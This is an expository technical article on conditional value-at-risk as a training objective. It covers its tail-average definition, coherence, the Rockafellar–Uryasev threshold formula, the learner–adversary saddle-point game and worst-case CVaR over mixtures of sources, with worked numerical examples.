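# Conditional value-at-risk as a robust learning objective: its saddle-point form and why it yields pessimistic solutions

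## Average loss, tail loss and the worst case

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5 per cent of outcomes for an investment or the 20 per cent of examples on which a classifier does worst. It began around 2000 as a measure of financial risk, and machine-learning researchers now also use it as a training objective. Minimising CVaR sacrifices some average performance to limit how badly the model can do on any sizeable part of the data. The training problem can be written as a game between a learner, who chooses the model, and an imaginary adversary, who chooses how much each case counts. The adversary may choose weightings that never occur in practice, and preparing for them often makes the model too cautious.

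### What an average hides

A loss ℓ(h) measures how badly a model h does on one example, such as the squared error of a forecast, or 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, picks the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples. Every example has the same weight in that average, so a group that supplies 2 per cent of the examples has 2 per cent of the weight. If the error rate on such a group doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, the overall error rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which a slight improvement on the other examples can offset.

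*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss combined with a high loss on some minority. Its main example is speech recognition, where systems with high overall accuracy have high error on minority accents, and it cites earlier work that found the same pattern in face recognition, part-of-speech tagging and video captioning. In one of the paper's toy problems, each user is at −1 or 1, the model outputs a single number θ, and a user's loss is the distance from θ to that user. Suppose 51 per cent of users are at −1. ERM then outputs θ = −1, which gives the majority no loss and everyone else a loss of 2, for an average of 0.98. The output θ = 0 would give every user a loss of 1, but ERM doesn't output it because the average loss is 0.02 higher.

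Retraining can widen the gap. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups started at equal size with similar, high accuracy, and users left the service in proportion to their error rate. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, and ERM then favoured the larger group. After 500 rounds, the smaller group had almost vanished from the data.

### From value-at-risk to conditional value-at-risk

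Banks had long summarised bad outcomes with a quantile called value-at-risk (VaR). At tail fraction α, VaR is the smallest number t such that at least 1 − α of the cases have a loss of t or less, so it separates the worst α of cases from the rest. (Finance papers usually quote the confidence level 1 − α, so a "95 per cent VaR" has α = 0.05.) Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, pointed out that VaR is the smallest loss in the worst α of cases. They found this a strange way to measure risk and argued that the natural measure is the average loss in those cases, which they called expected shortfall. Expected shortfall is the same quantity as CVaR, and some authors also call it the superquantile.

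The name CVaR comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, which the *Journal of Risk* published in 2000. They wanted a practical way to choose portfolios with a small risk of large losses, and tried theirs on a mix of the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-company shares. For simplicity they assumed a loss distribution without jumps. A finite sample always violates that assumption, because it puts a lump of probability, an "atom", on every loss it contains. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, dropped the assumption and gave the definition that researchers now use. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, write it as an average of quantiles:

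CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(u) du

For a finite list of equally likely cases, conditional value-at-risk is the average of the largest losses that make up a fraction α of the list. If that fraction is not a whole number of cases, the smallest of these losses counts only in part.

At α = 1, CVaR averages all the cases and equals the ordinary mean loss. Reducing α never lowers CVaR, because it removes the mildest cases from the tail. With n equally likely cases, CVaR reaches the maximum loss at α = 1/n and stays there for every smaller α. Changing α can therefore move the objective from ERM to training for the single worst example.

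### Ten losses, worked through

A model has losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 on ten equally likely examples, so its mean loss is 20/10 = 2. At α = 0.3 the tail consists of the three largest losses, and CVaR is their mean, (8 + 5 + 3)/3 = 5.33. At α = 0.25 the tail consists of two and a half examples, so the 8 and the 5 count in full, the 3 counts half, and CVaR is (8 + 5 + 1.5)/2.5 = 5.8.

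Because CVaR can count part of a case, it can differ from the average of the losses above VaR, which is how many people describe it. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) warn against this common mistake in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. At α = 0.25, VaR is 3. The losses of 3 or more average 5.33 but make up 30 per cent of the cases, while the losses strictly above 3 average 6.5 but make up only 20 per cent. No set of whole cases makes up exactly 25 per cent, so CVaR counts half of one.

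| α | VaR | Average of losses at or above VaR | CVaR | Average of losses strictly above VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.33 | 3.80 | 4.50 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4.50 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 5.33 | 5.80 | 6.50 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 5.33 | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 6.50 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 8.00 | 8.00 | undefined |

Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that CVaR always lies between the two simpler averages, and strictly between them when the tail boundary splits an atom that has larger losses above it. They also showed that CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the mean of the losses strictly above VaR. Here the weights are one fifth and four fifths, so CVaR is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6.5 = 5.8. The simpler averages also jump as α changes. When α falls from 0.30 to 0.29, the average of losses strictly above VaR jumps from 5.33 to 6.5, while CVaR rises from 5.33 to 5.41.

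Ties are a bigger problem in classification, where every loss is 0 or 1. Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, define CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at least VaR. For a classifier that errs on 10 per cent of examples, with α = 0.2, VaR is 0. Every example has a loss of at least 0, so the definition gives 0.1, the plain error rate. The correct value is 0.5, because half of the worst fifth of examples are errors. The paper's algorithms avoid this problem because they minimise a different expression, which has an adjustable threshold and handles ties correctly.

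Rounding causes a milder version of the same problem. Löhr and colleagues' sample estimate rounds the number of tail cases up, which gives 5.33 for the ten losses at α = 0.25, while Acerbi and Tasche's estimate rounds it down and gives 6.5. The difference is negligible with thousands of examples, but in a batch of ten it is larger than many of the effects one might want to measure.

### Coherence

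Between 1997 and 1999, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four properties that any sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it had all four. In terms of losses, the properties are as follows.

- Monotonicity: if one position loses at least as much as another in every case, its risk is at least as high.
- Sub-additivity: the risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks.
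- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Translation: adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk.

VaR is not sub-additive. Suppose that, out of ten equally likely cases, position X loses 1 only in the first and position Y loses 1 only in the second. At α = 0.15, each has a VaR of 0 because it loses nothing in nine cases out of ten. Together they lose 1 in two cases out of ten, so their combined VaR is 1, which exceeds the sum of their separate VaRs. CVaR is 0.67 for each position alone and 1 for both together, less than the sum of 1.33. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that CVaR has all four properties for every loss distribution with a finite average loss, including distributions with atoms.

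The practical benefit for a learner is convexity, which ensures that every local minimum is also a global minimum. A risk measure that is sub-additive and positively homogeneous is convex, and Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that if the loss on each example is convex in the model's parameters, so is CVaR. VaR is not guaranteed to be convex and can have many local minima.

VaR also does not depend on how large the worst losses are. Changing the 8 in the ten-loss example to 800 leaves VaR at α = 0.25 at 3 but raises CVaR from 5.8 to 322.6. CVaR's sensitivity is useful if the 800 is a real catastrophe, which a measure of risk ought to reflect, but harmful if it is a typing error, because the error would then dominate training. Sarykalin and colleagues favour CVaR on mathematical grounds but concede that VaR estimates are statistically more stable and that CVaR may do worse on new data when the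 tail is poorly modelled.

Rockafellar and Uryasev remarked from the start that their method would work outside finance. According to Löhr and colleagues, Takeda and Kanamori applied CVaR to support vector machines, a family of classifiers, in 2009, and later authors used it in reinforcement learning and in measures of fairness. Soma and Yoshida point out that most of the earlier optimisation literature assumed direct access to the loss distribution, whereas a learner has only a sample, and a low CVaR on the sample may not carry over to new data.

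### Groups that nobody has named

CVaR answers the complaint against ERM with a guarantee that any group making up at least a fraction α of the data has an average loss no higher than CVaR(α). If the group makes up a fraction p ≥ α, its average loss cannot exceed CVaR(p), the average over the worst fraction p of all cases, because no other selection of that size has a higher average. CVaR(p) is in turn at most CVaR(α), since widening the tail only adds cases with equal or lower loss. The argument doesn't depend on who is in the group, so it holds for speakers of a regional accent, for photographs taken at dusk, and for combinations of traits that no one has thought to record.

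In the two-position problem of Hashimoto and colleagues, the 49 per cent of users at 1 are such a group. CVaR at α = 0.49 is 2 for the ERM output θ = −1 and 1 for θ = 0, so minimising CVaR gives θ = 0, whose average loss is 0.02 higher than that of the ERM output.

The counterpart in finance is the "worst conditional expectation", the highest average loss over any event with probability above α. Acerbi and Tasche showed that CVaR is the largest value this measure can take for a given loss distribution. On a small sample, the measure can be lower than CVaR. Among the ten losses, the smallest groups that make up at least a quarter of the data have three members. The worst of these groups averages 5.33, below the CVaR of 5.8, because CVaR gives the third-largest loss half weight, while a group must count it in full.

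The guarantee does not cover groups smaller than a fraction α of the data. The two cases with losses 8 and 5 average 6.5, above the bound of 5.33 that CVaR at α = 0.3 gives for groups of three or more. Choosing α therefore means deciding in advance how small a group deserves protection. The guarantee is also only an upper bound. A group with losses 8, 1 and 0 averages 3, and a learner could lower CVaR a good deal without helping that group. Hashimoto and colleagues proved a similar bound for a different robust objective, based on the chi-square divergence (the average squared deviation of a density ratio from 1). They note that their bound is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them, and the same reasoning applies to CVaR. A CVaR computed on training data bounds only the losses of groups in that data, and extending the bound to new users takes a separate statistical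 argument.

### Distribution shift and distributionally robust optimisation

Under distribution shift, the data a model is used on follow a different distribution from its training data. CVaR covers one kind of shift, a change in proportions. Suppose a group grows from 10 per cent of the training data to 30 per cent of the users, while nothing changes within the group or among everyone else. Each case in the group now counts three times as much as before, and every other case counts seven ninths as much. No case's weight has grown by more than a factor of 3, so CVaR at α = 1/3 bounds the average loss after the shift. No choice of α protects against the arrival of an accent that is wholly absent from the training data, because its share rises from zero and no finite factor describes that change. Löhr and colleagues also point out that when a learner has misjudged the true distribution for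 lack of data, that distribution may lie outside the range CVaR covers.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) generalises this idea. The learner specifies a set of distributions and picks the model with the lowest average loss under the worst distribution in the set. CVaR training is DRO with the set of all distributions whose density is at most 1/α times that of the data. In the ten-loss example each case starts with probability 0.1, so at α = 0.25 the cap is 0.4. The worst distribution puts 0.4 on the loss of 8, 0.4 on the loss of 5 and the remaining 0.2 on the loss of 3, for an average of 3.2 + 2 + 0.6 = 5.8, the same number as before. Other DRO methods use different sets. Hashimoto and colleagues use a chi-square ball, and group DRO considers only groups labelled in the training data. The CVaR set has no restriction apart from the cap, so its worst distribution may not resemble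 any real population. In this example it gives no weight to seven of the ten cases.

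## From tail average to a game between learner and adversary

Computing CVaR as a worst case requires searching over every distribution whose density is at most 1/α times that of the data. The worst distribution changes whenever the model changes, so a learner would have to repeat the search throughout training. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula replaces this search with choosing a single number, the threshold η. One more step turns the formula into a game in which the learner chooses the model and η, and the adversary chooses a weight for each example.

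P is the data distribution, E[·] is an average over P, and E_Q[·] is an average over another distribution Q. "Sup" and "inf" mean the highest and lowest values that a choice can reach or come arbitrarily close to.

### The adversary's linear program

For a fixed model h, the starting point is

CVaR(h) = sup over Q of E_Q[ℓ(h)], where dQ/dP ≤ 1/α

The ratio dQ/dP is the factor by which Q raises or lowers the probability of each example. With n equally likely examples, the adversary chooses probabilities q₁, …, qₙ to maximise q₁ℓ₁ + … + qₙℓₙ. The probabilities must sum to 1, and each must lie between 0 and 1/(αn). This is a linear program because the objective and constraints are linear in the q's. As in the ten-loss example, the best plan is to start with the largest loss and work down, giving each example as much probability as the cap allows until none is left.

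*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) describes the same kind of set in terms of subpopulations. A distribution Q belongs to the set if the data distribution P could be a mixture of Q and some other distribution, with Q making up at least a share α. This is equivalent to the cap on the density ratio. If Q makes up a share α of P, then αQ cannot exceed P anywhere, because the rest of the mixture would need negative probabilities.

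In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) explains that every coherent measure of risk is the highest average loss over some set of distributions, and that the set determines the measure. He gives the cap for CVaR as 1/α, but his α is the confidence level, so the cap should be 1/(1 − α). At 95 per cent confidence the correct cap is 20, while 1/α is about 1.05, which would give the average over the worst 95 per cent of cases instead of the worst 5 per cent.

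### Replacing the distribution with a threshold

The requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 makes the adversary's problem awkward because it ties the examples together. The usual remedy in constrained optimisation is to drop such a requirement and penalise violations of it in the objective instead. The penalty rate is called a Lagrange multiplier, written here as η.

Write r for the density ratio dQ/dP. It lies between 0 and 1/α, and its average over the data is 1. For any number η, therefore,

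E[rℓ] = η + E[r(ℓ − η)]

because ηE[r] is just η. The examples no longer depend on each other, and r(ℓ − η) has a simple upper limit for each one. If the loss is above η, the limit is (1/α)(ℓ − η), which r reaches at its cap. If the loss is below η, the limit is 0, which r reaches at 0. Writing (t)₊ for t when t is positive and 0 otherwise gives

E[rℓ] ≤ η + (1/α)E[(ℓ − η)₊]

The left side is the average loss under any distribution in the set, and the right side is the same for all of them. Every η therefore gives an upper bound on CVaR, and the η that minimizes the right side gives the tightest bound.

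To see that the best bound is exact, set η to VaR. Let r be 1/α for losses above VaR and 0 for losses below it. At most a fraction α of the cases have losses above VaR, and at least a fraction α have losses at or above it, so some value of r between 0 and 1/α for the cases exactly at VaR makes the overall average 1. This r reaches the limit on every example, and the inequality becomes an equality. The result is the threshold formula:

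CVaR(h) = inf over η of { η + (1/α)E[(ℓ(h) − η)₊] }

For a finite sample, the same formula is the dual of the adversary's linear program, a second linear program with the same optimal value. It minimises η + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/(αn) over the threshold η and the variables uᵢ, where uᵢ represents example i's excess over the threshold and must be at least 0 and at least ℓᵢ − η. Rockafellar and Uryasev used this version to optimise portfolios. Because a portfolio's loss is linear in the amounts invested, they could choose the portfolio and the threshold in one linear program, whatever the distribution of returns.

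Rockafellar calls this perhaps the "most potent" formula for CVaR, and notes that it holds even when the loss distribution has jumps. He adds that quantile regression researchers had long used an equivalent minimisation, which Koenker and Bassett published in 1978. They wanted the minimising η, which is a quantile, and largely ignored the minimum value.

Learning theorists start from this formula partly because it holds even when the loss distribution has jumps. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) base their analysis on it in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* and note that it needs no continuity assumption. Duchi and colleagues prove a version for shifts in a model's inputs alone, where the average loss for each input replaces ℓ, and remark that an identical calculation covers shifts in whole examples, the case treated here. They add that if losses lie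 between 0 and M, so does the best η, so a learner only needs to search that range.

### The formula on the ten losses

For the ten losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, the direct calculation at α = 0.3 gave a CVaR of 5.33. The threshold formula gives the following values.

| η | Losses above η | Share of cases above η | η + (1/α)E[(ℓ − η)₊] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 0.6 | 6.67 |
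| 1 | 2, 3, 5, 8 | 0.4 | 5.67 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 8 | 0.3 | 5.33 |
| 2.5 | 3, 5, 8 | 0.3 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 5, 8 | 0.2 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 5, 8 | 0.2 | 5.67 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.1 | 6.00 |
| 8 | none | 0 | 8.00 |

At η = 2, for example, the excesses are 1, 3 and 6. They add up to 10, so their average over the ten cases is 1, and the formula gives 2 + 1/0.3 = 5.33. This is the minimum, and every η from 2 to 3 gives the same value.

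The third column explains the flat stretch. Raising η slightly raises the first term of the formula by the same amount and shrinks the excess of every case above η. The net slope is 1 − (share of cases above η)/α. It is negative below 2, where the share exceeds α = 0.3, zero between 2 and 3, where the share equals 0.3, and positive from 3 upwards, where the share is less than 0.3. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that the best thresholds always form a closed interval whose left endpoint is VaR, which is 2 here.

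In a sample of equally likely cases, a flat stretch appears when αn is a whole number k and the k-th and (k + 1)-th largest losses differ. At α = 0.25 the tail contains two and a half cases, so no threshold leaves exactly a quarter of the cases above it. The slope changes from −0.2 to 0.2 at η = 3, so this is the only best threshold. The value there is 3 + (0.2 + 0.5)/0.25 = 5.8, as before.

The formula also works when losses are tied. For the classifier that errs on 10 per cent of examples, with α = 0.2, it gives η + 5 × 0.1 × (1 − η) = 0.5 + 0.5η for any η between 0 and 1. This is smallest at η = 0, where it equals the correct CVaR of 0.5.

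### Weights in place of the positive part

The threshold formula contains no adversary. To bring one back, note that for any number t, (t)₊ is the largest value of wt when w can be anything from 0 to 1. If t is positive the best choice is w = 1, and if t is negative it is w = 0. Applying this to ℓ − η separately on every example gives

E[(ℓ − η)₊] = sup over w of E[w(ℓ − η)]

where w is now a function that assigns each example a weight between 0 and 1. Substituting this into the threshold formula and minimising over the model as well gives the game:

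inf over (h, η) of sup over w of R(h, η, w), where R(h, η, w) = η + (1/α)E[w(ℓ(h) − η)]

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (Setlur et al., 2023) uses an objective of this form but restricts the adversary to a subset of the weight functions. With the full set, the game is CVaR training.

In R, the model h determines the losses, and the threshold η determines how large a loss must be for the adversary to gain by giving it weight. The factor 1/α turns the weighted excesses over η into an average over the tail alone, and adding η converts that average excess into an average loss.

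The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 has disappeared from the adversary's side, since w may be any function with values from 0 to 1. Regrouping R shows where it went:

R(h, η, w) = (1/α)E[wℓ(h)] + η(1 − E[w]/α)

If the adversary fixes weights that average more than α, the bracket after η is negative, and the learner can push R down without limit by raising η. If the weights average less than α, the bracket is positive, and the learner can do the same by lowering η. η drops out only when the weights average exactly α, and R is then (1/α)E[wℓ(h)], the average loss under a proper distribution. The threshold η therefore acts as a Lagrange multiplier, and the learner's control of it forces the weights to average α.

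### The adversary's best reply

Once the learner has chosen h and η, the adversary gains from weight on an example with loss above η and loses from weight on an example with loss below η. Its best reply is

- w = 1 where the loss is above η,
- w = 0 where the loss is below η,
- any w from 0 to 1 where the loss equals η.

In the ten-loss example at α = 0.3, the adversary has a budget of three full weights. At a price of 1, it would choose four examples, those with losses 2, 3, 5 and 8, so the learner can reduce R by raising the price. At a price of 4, it would choose only the examples with losses 5 and 8, so the learner can reduce R by lowering the price. Between 2 and 3, it would choose exactly three examples, and changing the price within that range does not change R.

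Dividing the weights by α recovers the worst-case distribution. When w averages α, the distribution Q with density ratio dQ/dP = w/α has total probability 1, and since w is at most 1, the ratio is at most 1/α. Conversely, any Q in the original set corresponds to the weights w = α dQ/dP. At α = 0.3, the losses 3, 5 and 8 have weight 1, so Q gives each a probability of 0.1/0.3, or one third.

Because the adversary can give any weight from 0 to 1 to a loss equal to η, the weights can average exactly α even when losses tie or the tail contains a fraction of a case. At α = 0.25 and η = 3, the adversary gives full weight to the losses of 8 and 5. Its weight on the loss of 3 doesn't change R, which is 5.8, but does affect whether the learner would gain by changing η. If the weight is 0, the weights average 0.2 and R is 5.2 + 0.2η, so the learner would gain by lowering η. If it is 1, they average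 0.3 and R is 6.4 − 0.2η, so the learner would gain by raising η. If it is 0.5, they average 0.25 and R is 5.8 for every η. This weight of 0.5 corresponds to the half case in the direct calculation of CVaR. Multiplying each case's original probability of 0.1 by its weight and dividing by α gives the same worst distribution as before, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

The same reasoning applies to the classifier with a 10 per cent error rate. At η = 0, its errors get full weight and use half of the budget of 0.2. The correctly classified examples all have a loss equal to η, so the adversary can spread the other half over them in any way.

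At a threshold outside the best interval, the adversary's best reply doesn't average α, so it doesn't correspond to a distribution. R makes up the difference by adding or subtracting cases with loss η. At α = 0.3 and η = 5, only the 8 is above the threshold, so R counts the other two places in the tail as losses of 5 and equals (8 + 5 + 5)/3 = 6. The true tail contains a 3 in place of one of those 5s. At η = 1, the adversary includes a fourth case, with loss 2, but R subtracts only 1 for it, so R is (8 + 5 + 3 + 2 − 1)/3 = 5.67. Both values exceed the true tail average of 5.33, consistent with the earlier result that every threshold gives an upper bound.

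### Where the factor 1/α belongs

For a fixed model, the adversary can also choose w before the learner chooses η, and the value stays the same. The learner's freedom to move η forces the adversary to choose weights that average α, and the highest value of (1/α)E[wℓ] over such weights is CVaR by definition. The correct expression is

CVaR(h) = sup over w of inf over η of { η + (1/α)E[w(ℓ(h) − η)] }

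In their appendix, Setlur and colleagues pull 1/α outside the whole bracket at this step (equations 19 to 21), so that it also multiplies η. The weights would then have to average 1. Since no weight exceeds 1, every weight would equal 1, and the result would be the mean loss divided by α. For the ten losses, this gives 2/0.3 = 6.67 instead of the correct 5.33. Replacing η with αη inside the bracket corrects the error. The objective in the main text is unaffected because the factor is placed correctly there.

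Rockafellar and Uryasev suggested minimising the rescaled form αη + E[(ℓ − η)₊], which gives the same model and threshold as the original formula. It avoids dividing by α, which may be better numerically when α is small.

### The learner's choices

The learner minimises over the model h and the threshold η together, so η acts as one extra parameter. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that a pair (h, η) is optimal exactly when h has the lowest CVaR and η is an optimal threshold for that h. The minimisation also yields VaR, so the learner never has to compute it separately. With the weights fixed, choosing h is ordinary training on weighted examples.

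The joint problem also keeps the convexity that made CVaR attractive. If each example's loss is convex in the model's parameters, then R is convex in the parameters and η for any fixed w, because the weights are never negative and η enters linearly. Taking the maximum over w preserves this convexity.

The order of moves matters to the learner. In the game as written, the learner commits to h and η first, and the adversary then chooses w knowing both. Letting the adversary commit before the learner chooses the model can lower the value, unless the losses and the set of models meet certain conditions. The two-position problem from earlier, with 51 per cent of users at −1 and 49 per cent at 1, shows how moving first affects the learner's choice. Set α = 0.49 and suppose the learner outputs θ = −1. The adversary puts all its weight on the users at 1, and CVaR is 2. The best output against those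 weights would be θ = 1, but the adversary would then move all its weight to the users at −1, and CVaR would again be 2. For any θ between −1 and 1, the worst 49 per cent of users all come from whichever position is farther away, so CVaR is 1 + |θ|. The minimum is at θ = 0, as before, with a threshold of 1. Every user's loss then equals the threshold, so R is 1 whatever weights the adversary picks.

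## What the adversary mixes

Papers on CVaR use the word "mixture" for three things. The data may be a mixture of two hidden subpopulations, one of which the adversary chooses. The adversary may play a mixed strategy, choosing its weights at random. Or the data may come from several known sources in unknown proportions, which the adversary sets. The first two are other ways to describe ordinary CVaR. The third gives the adversary extra power, so the worst case can exceed the CVaR of each source alone.

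### Hidden subpopulations

Suppose the data distribution splits as

P = αQ₀ + (1 − α)Q₁

A share α of the cases comes from Q₀ and the rest from Q₁, and nobody records which case came from where. Duchi and colleagues let the adversary name any such Q₀, which, as noted earlier, always obeys the cap on the density ratio. For the converse, take any Q₀ whose density ratio is at most 1/α, with α below 1, and define

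Q₁ = (P − αQ₀)/(1 − α)

The cap keeps αQ₀ at or below P, so Q₁ is never negative. Its total probability is (1 − α)/(1 − α) = 1. Q₁ is therefore a distribution that completes the mixture, and the adversary's two sets are the same. Duchi and colleagues also allow Q₀ a share larger than α, but this adds no distributions to the set because a larger share means a tighter cap.

If Q₀ is the worst distribution in the ten-loss example at α = 0.25, the formula for Q₁ assigns probability 0 to the losses of 8 and 5, 0.067 to the loss of 3, and 0.133 to each of the other seven. The average loss is 5.8 under Q₀ and 0.73 under Q₁. Their weighted average is the overall mean, 0.25 × 5.8 + 0.75 × 0.73 ≈ 2.

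If P splits in this way, the weight w in the game equals α dQ₀/dP, the probability that a given case came from Q₀. A weight of 0.5 on the loss of 3 means that half of the cases like it belong to the hidden subpopulation. The data therefore need not determine which subpopulation a case belongs to. Two loan applicants with identical files and identical outcomes can belong to different subpopulations, and the CVaR bound still covers both.

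The components can be distributions of whole examples or of inputs alone, and the difference can be large. Suppose that at every input the model's loss is 10 in one case out of ten and 0 otherwise, because the labels are noisy. At α = 0.1, an adversary that selects whole examples can pick exactly those with loss 10, for an average loss of 10. An adversary that selects only inputs gets an average loss of 1 whichever inputs it picks. Duchi and colleagues prefer the input-only version when the relation between input and label is the same in every group, as when human annotators label what they see in the input. They concede that this relation can differ between groups. If the input is a type of crime and the label is re-offending, for example, unmeasured differences in income or location can change the relation, and reweighting only the inputs then misses part of the shift.

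### Choosing the weights at random

In a mixed strategy, the adversary picks a probability distribution δ over weight functions and draws w from it. The learner then faces the average of R over the draws. Since R = η + (1/α)E[w(ℓ(h) − η)] is linear in w apart from a constant, this average equals R at the average weighting:

E_{w∼δ}[R(h, η, w)] = R(h, η, w̄), where w̄ = E_{w∼δ}[w]

Because the objective is linear in the weighting, only the average weighting w̄ affects its expected value. If the set of weightings is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, the adversary can play w̄ directly and gains nothing from mixing. This is true of the CVaR adversary, since the functions with values from 0 to 1 form a convex set. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* uses the same linearity to show that a best mixed strategy can put all its probability on one weighting, before limiting how much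 information a mixed strategy may use.

Mixing can help an adversary whose set of allowed weights is not convex. Suppose the adversary must count each example either fully or not at all. If the learner has already fixed the model and the threshold η, this rule does not hurt the adversary, because full weight on losses above η and none on those below is a best reply anyway. But if the adversary commits first, the learner may be able to lower R without limit by moving η. This happens with ten examples and α = 0.25, because no set of whole examples gives weights that average 0.25.

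A coin toss repairs this. If the adversary chooses the losses {8, 5} on heads and {8, 5, 3} on tails, the average weighting gives the 3 a weight of one half. As in the earlier calculation, R is then 5.8 whatever η the learner picks. In general, mixing replaces the set of weightings with its convex hull, the set of all averages of its members. (A learner can randomise over models too, but the loss is rarely linear in the model, so an average of models usually can't stand in for the random choice.)

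### The CVaR set as mixtures of subsets

When αn is a whole number k, the adversary's distributions are exactly the mixtures of uniform distributions on subsets of k examples. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, derive this from a known fact about a polytope called the hypersimplex, but there is also a short direct proof.

A uniform distribution on k examples gives each of them probability 1/k = 1/(αn), which is the cap, so a mixture of such distributions can't exceed the cap either. Conversely, any distribution q in the CVaR set is such a mixture. To see this, let wᵢ = kqᵢ. These weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k. Lay segments of lengths w₁, …, wₙ end to end, choose a point u uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and pick the examples whose segments contain u, u + 1, …, u + k − 1. No segment is longer than 1, so each draw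 picks k different examples. Example i is picked with probability wᵢ, so averaging the uniform distributions on the drawn subsets gives it probability wᵢ/k = qᵢ.

With four examples and α = 0.5, k is 2. If the examples have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The draw selects examples 1 and 2 if u is below 0.4, examples 1 and 3 if u is between 0.4 and 0.8, and examples 2 and 4 otherwise. Mixing the three pairs in proportions 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 recovers the original probabilities.

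The average loss over a mixture of subsets can't exceed the average over its worst subset, so CVaR is the highest average loss of any subset of size k. For the ten losses at α = 0.3, there are 120 subsets of three, and {8, 5, 3} has the highest average, 5.33. If αn is not a whole number, each extreme distribution also gives one example partial weight.

Group DRO also takes the highest average loss over subsets of the examples, but it considers only the labeled groups. With 1,000 examples in ten groups of 100, it compares ten averages, while CVaR at α = 0.1 covers roughly 10¹⁴⁰ subsets. Chen and colleagues obtain both methods from one construction. The adversary spreads its probability equally over k examples, which must all be at distance 1 from each other. If every pair of examples is at distance 1, any k examples qualify, and the result is CVaR. If examples in different groups are at distance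 2, only whole groups of size k qualify, and the result is group DRO. The adversary's set contains these uniform distributions but not their mixtures. Adding the mixtures would not change the maximum, because the average loss is linear in the distribution.

### Known sources in unknown proportions

So far the data distribution P has been fixed. *Worst-Case Conditional Value-at-Risk with Application to Robust Portfolio Management* (Zhu and Fukushima, 2009) considers an investor with only partial information about P. In one of its settings, P is a mixture λ₁P₁ + … + λₘPₘ of known distributions with unknown proportions. These distributions could represent market regimes or, for a medical classifier, hospitals whose shares of future patients are unpredictable. In an earlier technical report of the same title, Zhu and Fukushima (2005) noted that the approach has uses outside finance.

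The adversary now chooses the proportions and then takes the worst fraction α of the resulting mixture. The worst-case CVaR is the highest CVaR it can reach this way. *Is being `Robust' beneficial?* (2019), a study of portfolios in the Indian market, reports that Zhu and Fukushima proved that this measure is coherent.

CVaR is concave in the distribution P, whereas an average loss is linear. This is because the threshold formula expresses CVaR as a minimum over η of functions linear in P, and any such minimum is concave. The CVaR of a mixture is therefore at least the weighted average of the sources' CVaRs, and it can exceed all of them.

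For example, with α = 0.2, a source A that always gives a loss of 5 has a CVaR of 5. Source B gives a loss of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The worst fifth of its cases is half tens and half zeros, so its CVaR is also 5. In an equal mixture of the two, 5 per cent of cases have a loss of 10 and 50 per cent have a loss of 5. The worst fifth consists of all the tens and enough fives to fill the remaining 15 per cent, so the CVaR is (0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 5)/0.2 = 6.25.

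Taking more cases from A replaces zeros in the tail with fives, which raises the tail average, but it also leaves fewer tens from B. The adversary does best with 8/9 of the cases from B and 1/9 from A. Tens then make up 8.9 per cent of all cases and fives 11.1 per cent, which together exactly fill the tail, and CVaR is 7.22. With more of B, zeros re-enter the tail and CVaR falls towards 5.

The learner can find this value without searching over proportions. For source j, let

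Fⱼ(h, η) = η + (1/α)Eⱼ[(ℓ(h) − η)₊]

where Eⱼ is the average over Pⱼ. The worst-case CVaR is

max over λ of min over η of { λ₁F₁(h, η) + … + λₘFₘ(h, η) } = min over η of max over j of Fⱼ(h, η)

Munari, Plückebaum and Weber (2023) prove a more general version in *Robust Portfolio Selection Under Recovery Average Value at Risk*. The bracket is linear in λ and convex in η, and η can be restricted to the range between the lowest and highest VaR among the sources. Both players then choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, so the maximum and minimum can be swapped by Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem. For fixed η, a weighted average of the Fⱼ can't exceed the largest of them, so the maximum over proportions equals the maximum over sources.

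In the example, F_A is 25 − 4η for η up to 5 and equals η after that, while F_B is 5 + 0.5η for η from 0 to 10.

| η | F_A | F_B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.00 | 5.00 | 25.00 |
| 4 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| 4.44 | 7.22 | 7.22 | 7.22 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

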